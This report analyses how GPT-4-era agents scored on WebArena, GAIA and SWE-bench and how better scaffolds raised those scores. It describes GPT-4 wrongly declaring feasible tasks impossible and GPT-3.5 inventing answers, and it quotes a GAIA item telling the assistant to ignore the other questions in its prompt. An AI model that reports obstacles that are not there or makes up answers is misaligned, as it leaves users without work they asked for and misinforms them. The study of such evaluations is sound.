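Recognizing an impossible task is still a useful skill, and an agent that invents a phone number for the shop deserves no credit. But a bare "N/A" looks the same whether the agent has searched the site thoroughly or given up on the first page. ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* explains that a corrected version of the suite requires the agent to return a specific status, such as that it did not find the item or lacked permission. An agent that always gave the same answer would then be right on only some of the impossible tasks.

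### How many tasks GPT-4 gave up too early

A rough calculation suggests that most of the 428 wrongly rejected tasks were beyond GPT-4's ability. The rejections left about 348 feasible tasks, of which GPT-4 completed 67, or 19 percent. If it could have completed the rejected tasks at the same rate, deleting the sentence would have gained it about 82 tasks, but it gained only 34.

So GPT-4 probably could not have completed most of the tasks it rejected, at least with this scaffold, and declaring a task impossible was often just how an unsuccessful run ended. This estimate is rough because the count of 428 comes from the earlier version's run, and because GPT-4 may have kept rejecting some feasible tasks after the researchers deleted the sentence. If it did, the gain of 34 understates how many of the rejected tasks it could have completed.

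The same reasoning applies more strongly to GPT-3.5. It declared 47.7 percent of all tasks impossible when the prompt contained the sentence. Without the sentence, it still completed no more feasible tasks, and it tended to invent answers, repeat invalid actions or run out of steps instead of giving up.

### Uneven results on similar tasks

Tasks from the same template usually require the same plan, so an agent that can do one should be able to do the others. In the runs without the sentence about impossible tasks, the models completed at least one task from 61 of the 241 templates. GPT-4 completed every task for only four of these templates, and GPT-3.5 for none.

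Some of this unevenness comes from differences between the tasks. GPT-4 "forked" a repository called metaseq, which means it copied the repository to the user's own account. It failed at forking all of Facebook's repositories, a task from the same template that also requires finding the right account and repeating the copying steps. Randomness probably contributed too, since at temperature 1.0 a model can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. If so, repeated attempts would have shown that GPT-4 could do more tasks than it completed in a single run.

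GPT-4's successes were also concentrated in certain kinds of task. If its 117 successes had been spread at random across the suite, they would have covered roughly 90 templates or more, instead of 61 at most. For about three quarters of the templates, neither GPT model completed any version of the task. GPT-4 therefore had a reasonable chance at some kinds of task and almost none at most others, so its average of 14 percent does not indicate its chance at any given task.

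The repeated templates also let developers tailor an agent to the suite. By 2024 an agent called STeP had reached 35.8 percent, more than double the best original score. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) calls this figure a misleading guide to performance on real websites, because WebArena's sites never change and the suite has no hidden tasks for checking whether an agent's methods carry over.

### Errors in the recorded runs

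Zhou and colleagues read through GPT-4's runs and described several typical errors. They counted only the wrongful rejections, so the examples show the kinds of mistake GPT-4 made but not how much each kind lowered the score.

When asked to fork Facebook's repositories, GPT-4 searched GitLab for "Facebook". GitLab lists matching projects by default, and there were none. The page outline also contained a link labeled "Users 1", which would have led to Facebook's account, but GPT-4 did not follow it and reported that the task was impossible.

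Another task asked for the best-selling product of 2022. GPT-4 answered from the home page of the shop's back office, which lists best sellers based on recent purchases. Figures for a particular year require a separate report. The sentence about impossible tasks did not cause this error, because the agent treated what it had found as the answer.

In a third run, GPT-4 kept typing "DMV area" into a search box until the run ended. The outline showed that the box already contained those words, and the prompt listed the typing as the previous action. A longer memory might have made the repetition more obvious, but the model already had enough information to avoid it.

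### Weak exploration as an explanation

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models lacked the ability to explore actively and recover from failure, and attribute this to their training. OpenAI had trained the GPT models largely to respond to the latest message in a conversation, which seldom requires looking for more information. Small differences in wording also tend to matter less in a conversation than on a web page, where one extra line can mean that a search box is already full.

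The prompt experiment weakens this explanation somewhat. Deleting one sentence from the prompt raised the number of feasible tasks GPT-4 completed by 34, to 101 in its best run. GPT-4 could explore well enough to complete those additional tasks, but the original prompt had encouraged it to stop too soon.

The sentence was reasonable, however, and human participants given largely the same instructions recognized every impossible task in their sample and completed 77 percent of the feasible ones. GPT-4's poor judgment about when to give up was therefore a real weakness, even if changing the prompt could partly hide it. Even without the sentence, GPT-4 failed 675 of the 776 feasible tasks.

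Faulty tasks and graders cannot explain most of these failures either. According to a leaderboard kept by Steel.dev, the best agents had scored above 70 percent on WebArena by early 2026, which they could not have done if most of the tasks were broken.

The scaffold is harder to rule out. Recovering from a failure requires a record of what has already failed, and the agent's prompt contained only the last action. The scaffold also cut off long pages, which makes a site harder to explore. The worked examples may have made matters worse, because both show only the first action of a run, and neither demonstrates how to go back from a wrong page or check a doubtful answer. In one, the agent reads a price on the current page and stops immediately, and in the other, it types a query into a search box.

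The errors with the "Users 1" link and the search box suggest that the model was at least sometimes at fault, since the information it needed was in the prompt. For the museum route and similar tasks, the missing memory is just as plausible a cause. Zhou and colleagues varied the model, the written reasoning, the temperature and the sentence about impossible tasks, but they did not report results with a longer history or longer pages. Their experiments therefore cannot show how much of the weak exploration came from GPT-4's training and how much from the scaffold.

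## How the general-assistant score of fifteen percent came about

On WebArena, GPT-4 always ran in much the same scaffold, so it was hard to tell the scaffold's weaknesses from the model's. GAIA allows a better comparison because Mialon and colleagues tested GPT-4 alone, with tools picked by a person, and inside AutoGPT. The score of 15 percent comes from the run with hand-picked tools, so it is the joint score of GPT-4 and the person who picked them. AutoGPT, which picked its own tools, scored about 5 percent.

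### Questions with one short answer

The answer to each GAIA question is a number, a few words or a short list. The researchers and paid annotators wrote the questions from sources that seemed likely to last, such as Wikipedia articles. Some questions come with a file, most often a spreadsheet or an image. The annotators had instructions to avoid any answer that appeared online in plain text, so an assistant usually has to combine several facts or work something out from a file.

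The annotators also recorded the steps and tools they used. The researchers then sorted the questions into three levels, applying these guidelines loosely:

| Level | Questions | Typical demands | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | No tools, or one tool and up to 5 steps | How many people enrolled in a certain clinical trial on acne? |
| 2 | 245 | Several tools and about 5 to 10 steps | By how many percent does the ice cream in a photo exceed or miss the US standard for butterfat, as Wikipedia gave it in 2020? |
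| 3 | 75 | Any number of tools and steps | Find the smaller-looking astronaut in a certain NASA picture. Who in that astronaut's training group spent the least time in space, and how many minutes was it? |

Mialon and colleagues report that, according to the annotators' records, 355 questions require web browsing, 154 require running code or calculating, 138 require understanding images, sound or video, and 129 require opening particular types of file. Many questions require more than one of these. No question requires the assistant to post, book or upload anything, because the researchers did not want agents spamming live websites. GAIA is less demanding than WebArena in this respect.

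A script compares the final answer with the reference and ignores small differences such as capitalization. It gives no partial credit and does not check the reasoning. The prompt specifies the format, and models at GPT-4's level followed it easily, so formatting did not lower the scores, unlike on SWE-bench. Guessing rarely works, and GAIA has no equivalent of the "N/A" answer that earned 4 percent on WebArena. When the researchers typed the questions into a search engine and read the first page of results, they could answer 7.4 percent of the Level 1 questions and none of the others.

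### The enrollment question step by step

The acne trial concerned the bacterium *H. pylori* and ran from January to May 2018. The question asks for the enrollment listed on the website of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency. One annotator answered it as follows:

1. Searched Google for "nih".
2. Clicked the top result, the agency's website.
3. Typed "h pylori acne" into the site's search box.
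4. Opened the "More" menu and selected "Clinical Trials".
5. Clicked the result about *H. pylori* and acne.
6. Checked that the dates matched.
7. Opened the "Tabular View" of the trial's record.
8. Scrolled down to "Actual Enrollment" and wrote down 90.

None of this requires medical knowledge, but the number appears only at the end, and a person who skipped the date check could copy it from the wrong trial. The list has eight steps, more than the guideline for Level 1 allows, though somebody who already knew the agency's trial registry could skip the first few. The levels therefore measure how much work the annotators did, which is only a rough guide to how much a question requires.

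### What "GPT-4 with plugins" was

Plugins were outside services that ChatGPT could call. As OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains, the user chose which to enable, and ChatGPT then put their documentation into the model's prompt. The model controlled when it called them, and MIT Sloan warned users in a guide that it might not call them at all.

For each question, Mialon and colleagues guessed which capabilities mattered most and chose either Advanced Data Analysis, a mode in which GPT-4 could run code and read uploaded files, or up to three third-party plugins. They often combined one plugin for reading links, one for browsing and one for calculating. Developers could not call plugins from a program, so the researchers entered the questions into ChatGPT by hand.

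The person's choice indicated to GPT-4 whether the solution required looking something up or computing it. This is much weaker help than the oracle setting on SWE-bench, which gave the model the exact files to edit. GPT-4 still had to write its own search queries, choose pages and recognize the answer.

The tools also had gaps. OpenAI had blocked internet access for code that ChatGPT ran, so neither mode was well suited to a question that needed both an attached file and a web search, such as the one about ice cream. OpenAI's browsing plugin retrieved pages only as text and could not submit forms, so a model using it on the acne question probably could not have used the agency's search box and would have had to find the trial through Bing.

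OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's browser in early July 2023 because ChatGPT had used content from behind paywalls, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Browse with Bing returns after being disabled 3 months ago*. Third-party plugins also changed or disappeared during the tests. Mialon and colleagues therefore call their result an "oracle" estimate of what GPT-4 could do with stable plugins and automatic selection, and caution that others could not easily reproduce it. Nobody could repeat the test after March 19, 2024, when OpenAI stopped new plugin chats, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on its developer forum.

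The score is not an upper limit, despite the word "oracle." The researchers could misjudge which tools a question needed, and better plugins might have raised the score no matter who chose them.

### Scores by level

The last column of this table weights each level by its number of questions.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 4.2% |
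| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 7.0% |
| AutoGPT, using GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 14.6% |
| Human annotators | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 91.7% |

For GPT-4 with plugins, the calculation is

(146 × 30.3 + 245 × 9.7 + 75 × 0) / 466 ≈ 14.6

The fifteen percent score corresponds to about 68 correct answers, 44 at Level 1 and 24 at Level 2. The average depends heavily on how many questions of each level the suite contains. With equal numbers from each level, the same performance would have produced 13.3 percent, and with only Level 1 questions, 30 percent.

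A score of zero on 75 Level 3 questions doesn't prove that GPT-4 could never answer one. A system with a true success rate of 4 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of missing all 75.

The other scores are uncertain too, because a model can find an answer in one run and miss it in the next. Mialon and colleagues describe GAIA as robust to randomness because each question has only one correct answer, but this makes only the grading consistent. GPT-4's Level 1 score, an average of three runs, has a margin of 2.5 points either way. The researchers give no margin for the plugin and AutoGPT scores, which seem to come from single runs.

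### Why AutoGPT did little better than GPT-4 alone

AutoGPT is an open-source program, first released in March 2023, that has a model break a goal into smaller tasks and carry them out with tools such as web search. On GAIA it answered 22 questions, and GPT-4 alone answered about 20. AutoGPT did better at Level 1, with 21 correct answers against about 13, but at Level 2 it answered just one of 245 questions, while GPT-4 alone answered about six. (The paper's text calls AutoGPT's results disappointing even at Level 1 compared with GPT-4 alone, which contradicts its own table.)

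The tools seem to have helped with short questions and hurt performance on longer ones. GPT-4 could sometimes answer without searching, and AutoGPT may have lost some of these answers by making it run a search that failed. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the prompts and settings AutoGPT used to call GPT-4 were the problem, and wanted a new evaluation.

Other evidence points to the software. The notes for version 0.5.0 of AutoGPT list a rewrite of the code that generates prompts, more accurate extraction of commands from the model's replies, and a fix for a broken web search command. These faults may or may not have affected the version tested on GAIA. E2B's *Experimental attempt to make GPT4 fully autonomous*, an entry in a directory of agents, lists GPT-3.5 as the model that AutoGPT used for summaries. If the GAIA run worked this way, GPT-4 received some of its material only as summaries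 from a weaker model.

*AutoGen* (2023), which presents a rival framework, also reports difficulty getting AutoGPT to follow the instructions for a set of browser tasks. A careless setup is less likely to explain AutoGPT's results on GAIA, because one of that paper's authors, Craig Swift, worked at AutoGPT.

GPT-4 may also have been weak at choosing actions. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested AutoGPT-style agents in simulated shopping and household tasks. The agents did significantly better when a smaller model, trained on examples of such tasks, suggested what to do next.

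AutoGPT and the system with plugins also had different tools, prompts and settings, so the gap between their scores of 4.7 and 14.6 percent doesn't show how much it helped to have a person choose the tools. GPT-4 could also score higher when tools were selected automatically. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists a later automatic agent built on GPT-4 that scored 24 percent on the 300 questions whose answers are not public.

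### Missing tools and faulty reasoning

Some of GPT-4's failures had nothing to do with its reasoning. One question asks in which city certain specimens from Vietnam, described in a 2010 paper, ended up. GPT-4 alone replied that it could not browse the internet and gave "Unable to provide" as its answer. With browsing switched on, it ran a single search and found a catalogue whose title says that the specimens are in the Zoological Institute in St. Petersburg. It answered correctly. (The answer was evidently online in plain text, despite the instructions to the annotators.)

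A spreadsheet of sales at a fast-food chain presented a similar obstacle. The task was to find total food sales, excluding drinks. In Advanced Data Analysis mode, GPT-4 wrote a few lines of code that opened the file and added up the columns for burgers, hot dogs, salads, fries and ice cream, leaving out soda. GPT-4 plainly interpreted the task correctly, but it could not have opened the file without the tool.

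GPT-4 could use one search result to improve its next query. Another question was about the color of the object under which James Bond hides with a companion at the end of *Goldfinger*. GPT-4 first searched for the color of the object in the ending scene. After reading a page about the ending, it searched for the color of the parachute and gave the right answer, orange and white. However, the researchers obtained this run with the browser that OpenAI later withdrew, and they could not reproduce it with the replacement.

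GPT-4's reasoning was clearly at fault on a puzzle about a Rubik's cube. Somebody has taken the cube apart and removed one of its 12 two-colored pieces, and the task is to identify it. According to the clues, the pieces already found include all four with blue on them, the other three with orange, the other three with red, and the one with green and yellow, which leaves only the green and white piece.

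GPT-4 laid out the colors of the cube correctly and restated the clues, including that the red pieces had been found. It then answered "red and yellow", a piece it had just ruled out. A web search would not have helped. A short program could have listed the 12 pieces and crossed off the ones found, but GPT-4 would still have had to translate the clues into code correctly.

Mialon and colleagues found that GPT-4 and other assistants struggled with puzzles, many of which are at Level 1. But such questions can account for only a small part of the low score, because the annotators' records list just 32 questions involving work that a model can do without tools. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reprints one of the simplest, which tells the assistant to ignore the other questions in the prompt and write only the word "Guava".

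The scores give a rough minimum for the effect of missing tools. At Level 1, GPT-4 alone failed on about 133 questions, and hand-picked plugins available in 2023 raised the number of correct answers by about 31, equal to nearly a quarter of those failures. At Level 2, the gain was about 18 out of 239 failures, or 8 percent.

The causes of the remaining failures are harder to identify. GPT-4 may have reasoned badly, searched for the wrong thing or stopped too soon, but a plugin may also have failed to load a page or read an image. Mialon and colleagues published examples that illustrate these causes, but they could not count the failures of each kind because OpenAI's programming interface did not supply detailed logs of tool calls.

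### Time spent on each question

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with plugins | 39 seconds | 32 seconds | – |
| AutoGPT | 7.6 minutes | 11.7 minutes | – |
| Human annotators | 6.8 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 17.7 minutes |

People took about 50 percent longer on Level 2 questions than on Level 1 questions, but GPT-4 with plugins took slightly less time on Level 2. This suggests that it did little extra work when a question needed more steps, and that it often answered early or gave up. The evidence is indirect, since a model reads a page far faster than a person and the times don't show how many pages it opened.

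More time alone did not help. AutoGPT worked on Level 2 questions for about as long as a person did and answered one of the 245 correctly. At its average speed, attempting all of them would have taken about 48 hours.

Mialon and colleagues concluded that a person working with GPT-4 and plugins offered the best ratio of score to time. At Level 1, the system needed about two minutes for each correct answer, and people needed about seven. But this comparison leaves out the time needed to identify wrong answers. Seven in ten of the system's Level 1 answers were wrong, and a user without the answer key would have to check every answer, which could take as long as doing the search by hand.

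### GAIA as a milestone towards general intelligence

Mialon and colleagues wrote that solving GAIA would be a milestone in AI research. They had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. They argued that AGI depends on being as robust as an average person on simple but laborious tasks, where one mistake in a long series of steps ruins the result.

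"GAIA: A Benchmark for General AI Assistants" proposes assessing a system that solves the suite in terms of t-AGI, since people need roughly 6 to 17 minutes for a GAIA question. A t-AGI is a system that, on most tasks, beats most human experts who have time *t* to complete them. The paper also suggests that a system that solves GAIA would count as a "competent" general AI in a framework by Morris and colleagues, one level above ChatGPT.

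The argument is somewhat convincing. GPT-4 did well on a simulated bar exam but failed most of GAIA's questions, which The Decoder, a technology news site, described as simple tasks that humans can easily solve, so such exams clearly did not measure some of the abilities these tasks require. GAIA's questions also cover many subjects, websites and file types, so an agent that had mastered only a few sites could not score well.

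But GAIA doesn't come close to testing the definition of t-AGI. The definition requires a system to beat experts on most tasks, while GAIA compares it with non-experts on one kind of task, finding or working out a short fact. The questions are all in English, and they are much more precise than ordinary requests because each must have exactly one answer. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that a real user would ask something vaguer, and that a good assistant would then cite its sources or choose the most trustworthy one, which GAIA does not test. It also does not test longer work. As *pAI/MSc* (2026) points out, a system can score well on GAIA and still fail to write a coherent research paper with proper evidence.

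Mialon and colleagues partly concede the point, calling GAIA a first step and warning against treating it as general proof of an assistant's success. Their 2024 conference version adds that researchers still had to agree on what a truly general assistant is.

A low score is an even weaker guide to a model's distance from AGI, since hand-picked plugins more than tripled GPT-4's score without changing the model. Mialon and colleagues accept this because they meant GAIA to evaluate whole systems, including their tools. By 2025, automatic agents had reached about 65 percent on the public questions, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), but their tools had improved as well as their models.

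## The same models with better interfaces

GPT-4 Turbo resolved about 30 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks when it had to write each patch in a single pass from retrieved files. In 2024, with no further training, it resolved 286 of them using SWE-agent, a new scaffold that let it search the repository, edit files and run code. New scaffolds also roughly tripled its scores on WebArena and GAIA. Because the model is the same or nearly the same in each comparison, these results are the most direct evidence of how far the first scores understated what the models could already do.

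### The commands in SWE-agent

A programmer can do almost anything in a Linux shell, a window for typing text commands, but the shell suits people better than language models. One search can return hundreds of irrelevant lines, all of which go into the model's prompt, and a command that changes a file often prints nothing to show whether it worked. In *SWE-agent*, a group at Princeton that included several of SWE-bench's creators kept the shell but added some simpler commands:

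- Three search commands look for a file by name, or for a word in one file or a whole folder. They list at most 50 matches. If there are more, the scaffold asks the model to narrow its search.
- A viewer shows 100 lines of a file at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. The model can scroll or jump to a particular line.
- An edit command replaces a range of lines with new text, and the viewer then shows the result.
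- A submit command ends the run. The scaffold then generates the patch from the model's edits, so the model never has to write one in the format that had spoiled most of GPT-4's answers.

After each edit, a program called a linter checks the file for errors such as wrong indentation or undefined names. If the edit has introduced one, the scaffold undoes the edit and shows the model the error, the edited lines and the original lines. This prevents one bad edit from leading to a string of others, but it can also block an edit that is one step in a correct change. To remove an input from a function, for example, a model has to delete every use of it first or make all the changes in a single edit.

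Each prompt contains the model's earlier reasoning and commands, but only the last five results in full. The scaffold replaces each older result with a short note that the output has been omitted. The original WebArena agent, by comparison, saw only its last action. The prompt also includes a demonstration of a solved task and some tips, such as reproducing the bug before trying to fix it. The researchers wrote the tips after reading failed runs on a separate set of development tasks.

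One successful run involved a bug in Requests, a Python package for fetching web pages. A user had reported that Requests garbled the word "GET" when a program supplied it as raw bytes, so the web server returned a "page not found" error.

1. GPT-4 Turbo searched for the file sessions.py and opened it.
2. It searched the file for the function that converted the word, and found the call on line 428.
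3. It edited the code to decode raw bytes first.
4. It wrote a short script that sent a request like the one in the report, ran it, and got a normal reply.
5. It deleted the script and submitted its fix, which passed the tests.

This task is one of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite. GPT-4 Turbo had resolved none of Lite's six Requests tasks when it worked from retrieved files in a single pass.

### Results on SWE-bench

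| Method | GPT-4 Turbo, full suite | GPT-4 Turbo, Lite | Claude 3 Opus, full suite | Claude 3 Opus, Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved files, single pass | 1.31% | 2.67% | 3.79% | 4.33% |
| Plain Linux shell | – | 11.00% | – | – |
| SWE-agent | 12.47% | 18.00% | 10.46% | 13.00% |

SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's score more than ninefold on the full suite and almost sevenfold on Lite, where the number of resolved tasks rose from 8 to 54. With only a plain shell, the model resolved 33 of the Lite tasks. The ability to act at all therefore accounts for about 25 of the 46 additional tasks, and SWE-agent's special commands and other features account for the remaining 21.

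The shell agent also did better with a demonstration and resolved only 22 tasks without one. The introduction to *SWE-agent* puts the advantage over the shell at 10.7 percentage points, but that figure compares SWE-agent with a demonstration to a shell agent without one. The advantage is 7 points if both agents have a demonstration and 9 points if neither does.

Later scaffolds raised GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite well above SWE-agent's 18 percent. In its announcement of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's scores on Lite ranged from 2.7 percent with an early retrieval method to 28.3 percent with CodeR, a 2024 system that divides the work among several agents.

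### What each part of SWE-agent contributed

The researchers removed or changed one part of SWE-agent at a time and ran GPT-4 Turbo on Lite again.

| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
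| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full history instead of the last five results | 15.0% |
| No demonstration | 16.3% |

Six runs of the complete system scored between 17.3 and 18.7 percent, so drops of 3 points or more after removing a part are probably not due to chance. Smaller drops are less certain. The drops may overstate how much each part matters, because the researchers tuned the system with all the parts in place and did not retune it after removing one.

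The edit command mattered most. Without it, the model had to rewrite whole files or use the shell's editing commands, which are awkward for multi-line changes. The model then did no better than in the plain shell, even though it still had the search commands and the viewer.

A poorly designed command can be worse than none. In one version of the interface, search showed one match at a time, as in many text editors, with a command to move to the next. GPT-4 Turbo tended to go through every match, which used up its budget or filled its context window. It resolved 12.0 percent of the tasks with this search and 15.7 percent with no search commands.

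Too much text also lowered the score, as it had in the original retrieval experiments. The model did worse when the viewer showed whole files or when the prompt kept all the earlier results. People can easily skip irrelevant lines, so a tool that suits them may work poorly for a model.

Even in the complete system, GPT-4 Turbo struggled with editing. In 52 percent of its runs on the full suite, the linter rejected at least one edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5 percent chance of eventually succeeding, but after one rejection the chance fell to 57.2 percent.

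The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the unresolved Lite runs by cause of failure. In about half of them, GPT-4 Turbo had changed a reasonable part of the code, but its fix was wrong or too narrow. In another 23 percent, it had got stuck in a series of failed edits. GPT-4o's labels are only a rough guide, since the researchers checked them against just 15 hand-labeled runs (it agreed on 87 percent). But they suggest that faulty fixes, already common in the single-pass runs, were still the main problem when the model could find and test the code.

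### A smaller gain for Claude 3 Opus

Claude 3 Opus gained less than GPT-4 Turbo. Its score rose by a factor of 2.8 on the full suite and 3 on Lite. With retrieved files, it had resolved nearly three times as many tasks as GPT-4 Turbo on the full suite, but it resolved fewer in SWE-agent, so a ranking of models from one scaffold may not hold in another.

The comparison was not quite fair to Opus. The researchers had designed SWE-agent for GPT-4 Turbo, and they stopped any run that had cost $4. Opus was more expensive, so more than half of its runs on the full suite reached the limit, compared with 30 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's. The scaffold still submitted the edits Opus had made by then, but only 35 of these runs resolved their task. A higher limit might have helped, though probably not much, because successful runs tended to finish early. Opus also has no plain-shell result, so it is unclear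 how much of its gain came from the special commands.

The researchers also tried the interface with open models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, but these performed poorly as agents and gained too little to be worth reporting. Llama 3's context window of 8,000 tokens was too small for a long run. The standard GPT-4 of March 2023 had a window of about the same size, so it might not have gained much either.

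### Fewer actions and shorter pages on WebArena

In *AgentOccam*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried three changes to improve the WebArena agent, without adding other models, worked examples or strategies for particular websites. They argued that the main problem was a mismatch between language models, which learn mostly from ordinary text, and an interface full of mouse actions and page code.

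They shortened the list of actions. The model could no longer hover over an item, press key combinations, switch between tabs or enter a web address. It could still click, type and go back, and it gained commands for taking notes and returning to the home page. They also removed scrolling and put the whole page into the prompt.

The scaffold simplified the text of each page. A page outline often lists the same label twice, once as text and once as a link, so the scaffold merged the two. It also rewrote tables and lists more compactly. To give the model a memory, it prompted the model at each step to pick the items on the page that mattered, and kept only those items and their surroundings for later prompts.

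Finally, they let the model organize its own plan. It could use a "branch" command to break a goal into smaller ones and a "prune" command to abandon a failing plan and return to an earlier one. The scaffold then left out pages that belonged to other parts of the plan.

The researchers ran the original WebArena agent with GPT-4 Turbo and then added the changes one after another.

| Agent, with changes added in order | Success rate | Steps per task | Page text per step |
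|---|---|---|---|
| Original WebArena agent | 16.5% | 6.2 | 2,210 tokens |
| Shorter list of actions | 25.9% | 13.3 | 1,652 tokens |
| Whole pages instead of scrolling | 31.7% | 12.7 | 3,376 tokens |
| Simplified page text | 37.1% | 12.0 | 2,891 tokens |
| Selected parts of earlier pages | 38.2% | 8.6 | 3,051 tokens |
| Planning commands (AgentOccam) | 43.1% | 9.0 | 2,931 tokens |

The largest gain came from the first and simplest change. The original agent typed in web addresses 511 times, although it had little way of knowing which ones existed on the site. With the shorter list of actions, it clicked three times as often and took twice as many steps before it stopped. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the agent giving up less quickly, as GPT-4 also did in 2023 after Zhou and colleagues deleted the sentence about impossible tasks.

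The gain from the planning commands is harder to explain. GPT-4 Turbo completed about 40 more tasks with the commands available, but it used them only 81 times across the 812 tasks. It used the "go back" command 339 times, up from 94, so the new instructions may have made it more likely to leave a bad page even when it didn't write a plan. Each version ran only once, so chance could account for part of the difference.

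The same changes also helped a different model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. On a sample of 190 tasks, they raised its score from 11.6 to 33.7 percent, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 14.2 to 44.2 percent.

AgentOccam's score fell to 41.1 percent when Yang and colleagues added the hand-written strategies of STeP, the agent tailored to WebArena. One strategy was to open the alphabetical list of forums, and in one task the agent kept following it after finding a suitable forum. A more general addition raised AgentOccam's score to 45.7 percent. GPT-4 Turbo proposed several actions at each step, and a second call to the model chose among them.

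### Whether missing memory had caused the failures

The AgentOccam results help show how much of GPT-4's weak exploration was caused by the original scaffold. Showing whole pages instead of cutting them off raised the score by 5.8 points. Restoring parts of earlier pages added only 1.1 points, though it reduced steps per task by more than a quarter.

Of the 48 tasks that involve more than one site, such as the museum route, the original agent solved eight (16.7 percent) and AgentOccam seven (14.6 percent), although these tasks should have benefited most from a better memory. On the forum tasks, the score rose from 21.7 percent with the original agent to 61.3 percent with AgentOccam.

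Poor memory was therefore probably not the only obstacle in the longest tasks. The result is not conclusive, because AgentOccam also removed the commands for switching tabs, which are most useful when a task involves several sites. But the model could take notes, see selected parts of earlier pages and return to a page that listed all the sites, and it still failed on 41 of the 48 tasks.

### GPT-4 Turbo as an automatic assistant on GAIA

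GPT-4 Turbo answered 7 percent of the GAIA questions by itself. Wu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *OS-Copilot*, used a version of it from November 2023 in an agent called FRIDAY, which can run programs, browse the web and open files on an ordinary computer. FRIDAY handles a question as follows:

1. The model breaks the question into smaller tasks.
2. For each one, the scaffold searches a collection of tools for one that fits. If it finds none, the model writes a new tool as a short Python program.
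3. The scaffold runs the tool, and a further call to the model judges whether the result completes the task.
4. If it doesn't, the model revises the tool or the plan, with at most three attempts.

On the questions whose answers are not public, FRIDAY scored 40.9 percent at Level 1, 20.1 percent at Level 2 and 6.1 percent at Level 3. Its average, weighted by the number of questions at each level, was about 24 percent, compared with about 15 percent for GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins.

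FRIDAY began with four basic tools and wrote nine more while practicing on GAIA's public questions. Without these nine it scored about 22 percent, so practice explains little of its lead. Wu and colleagues give most of the credit to planning and self-correction, but they did not test FRIDAY without self-correction. AutoGPT, which was similar in other respects, scored only about 5 percent, but it used an older GPT-4 and may have had software faults. FRIDAY could also search the web and process a file while working on the same question, which neither of the ChatGPT modes in the original test did well. That alone could account for some of the improvement at Level 2.

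### Newer versions of GPT-4

On WebArena, part of the rise from 14.4 to 43.1 percent comes from a change of model. Zhou and colleagues had used the GPT-4 of 2023, and Yang and colleagues used a GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024. Their run of the original agent with the newer model allows the gain to be split:

43.1 − 14.4 = (16.5 − 14.4) + (43.1 − 16.5)

28.7 = 2.1 + 26.6

The new model accounts for about 2 of the 29 points, and perhaps less, because Yang and colleagues also corrected errors in the graders, which would have raised the score of 16.5 percent a little even with the same model. They used the corrected graders for both agents, so the corrections do not explain the remaining 26.6 points.

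This calculation does not show that the GPT-4 of 2023 would also have gained 26.6 points. A newer model may do no better than an older one with a bad interface but make better use of a good one. GPT-4's standard 8,192-token window would also have left little room for instructions and history, because the pages of the shop's back office averaged 5,400 tokens with scrolling removed.

The comparisons on SWE-bench avoid this difficulty because both sides use GPT-4 Turbo. SWE-agent used the version that OpenAI released in November 2023, a month after SWE-bench came out. The model could therefore have fixed 12 percent of the bugs almost from the start with the right software, which nobody had yet built.

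### Tuning to the test

Developers can also raise a score by adjusting a scaffold to suit the tasks in a suite. This risk seems small for SWE-agent, because its developers read failed runs and chose its settings on SWE-bench's separate development tasks, which come from other software projects. On 37 of these tasks, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged from 8.7 to 15.1 percent depending only on the settings for temperature, viewer size and history length.

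WebArena has no separate development tasks. Yang and colleagues used a sample of 190 of the 812 test tasks as their development set, so some of AgentOccam's design may suit WebArena in particular. They reduced this risk by using general rules that apply to any web page. They also tested the agent on 129 tasks on real websites, where it scored 54.3 percent and Agent-E, a more complicated agent, scored 51.9 percent. That suggests AgentOccam works outside WebArena, but they did not run the original WebArena agent on the same tasks, so the size of the gain there is unknown.

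*AutoAgent* (2025) lists a leaderboard score of 34.6 percent for FRIDAY on GAIA's public questions, 10 points above its score on the hidden ones. FRIDAY had practiced on the public questions, which could explain the gap, though the leaderboard run may also have used a different model. The score on the hidden questions is the safer guide to FRIDAY's performance.

### More computation per task

An agent calls the model many times, so it costs more than a single pass. On the full SWE-bench suite, GPT-4 Turbo cost an average of $1.59 per resolved task in SWE-agent and $0.13 with retrieved files. The higher cost does not weaken the evidence that the first score understated the model's ability, since spending more on a task counts as elicitation. But any method with 12 times the budget might have done as well as SWE-agent.

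On Lite, SWE-agent resolved 64 percent more tasks than the plain shell, while its cost per resolved task was only 14 percent higher ($1.67 compared with $1.46). The design of the commands therefore mattered independently of the budget.

A larger budget would probably not have resolved many more tasks. Successful runs of GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent took a median of 12 steps and cost a median of $1.21, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21 steps and $2.52. For 93 percent of the resolved tasks, the run ended before reaching the $4 limit. When its first approach failed, the model usually kept editing the same code instead of looking elsewhere.

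On WebArena, AgentOccam read about twice as much page text per task as the original agent. Most of that increase came with the shorter list of actions, which roughly doubled the number of steps. The later changes raised the score by another 17 points but increased the page text per task by only about a fifth.

### Scaffolds for the models of 2025

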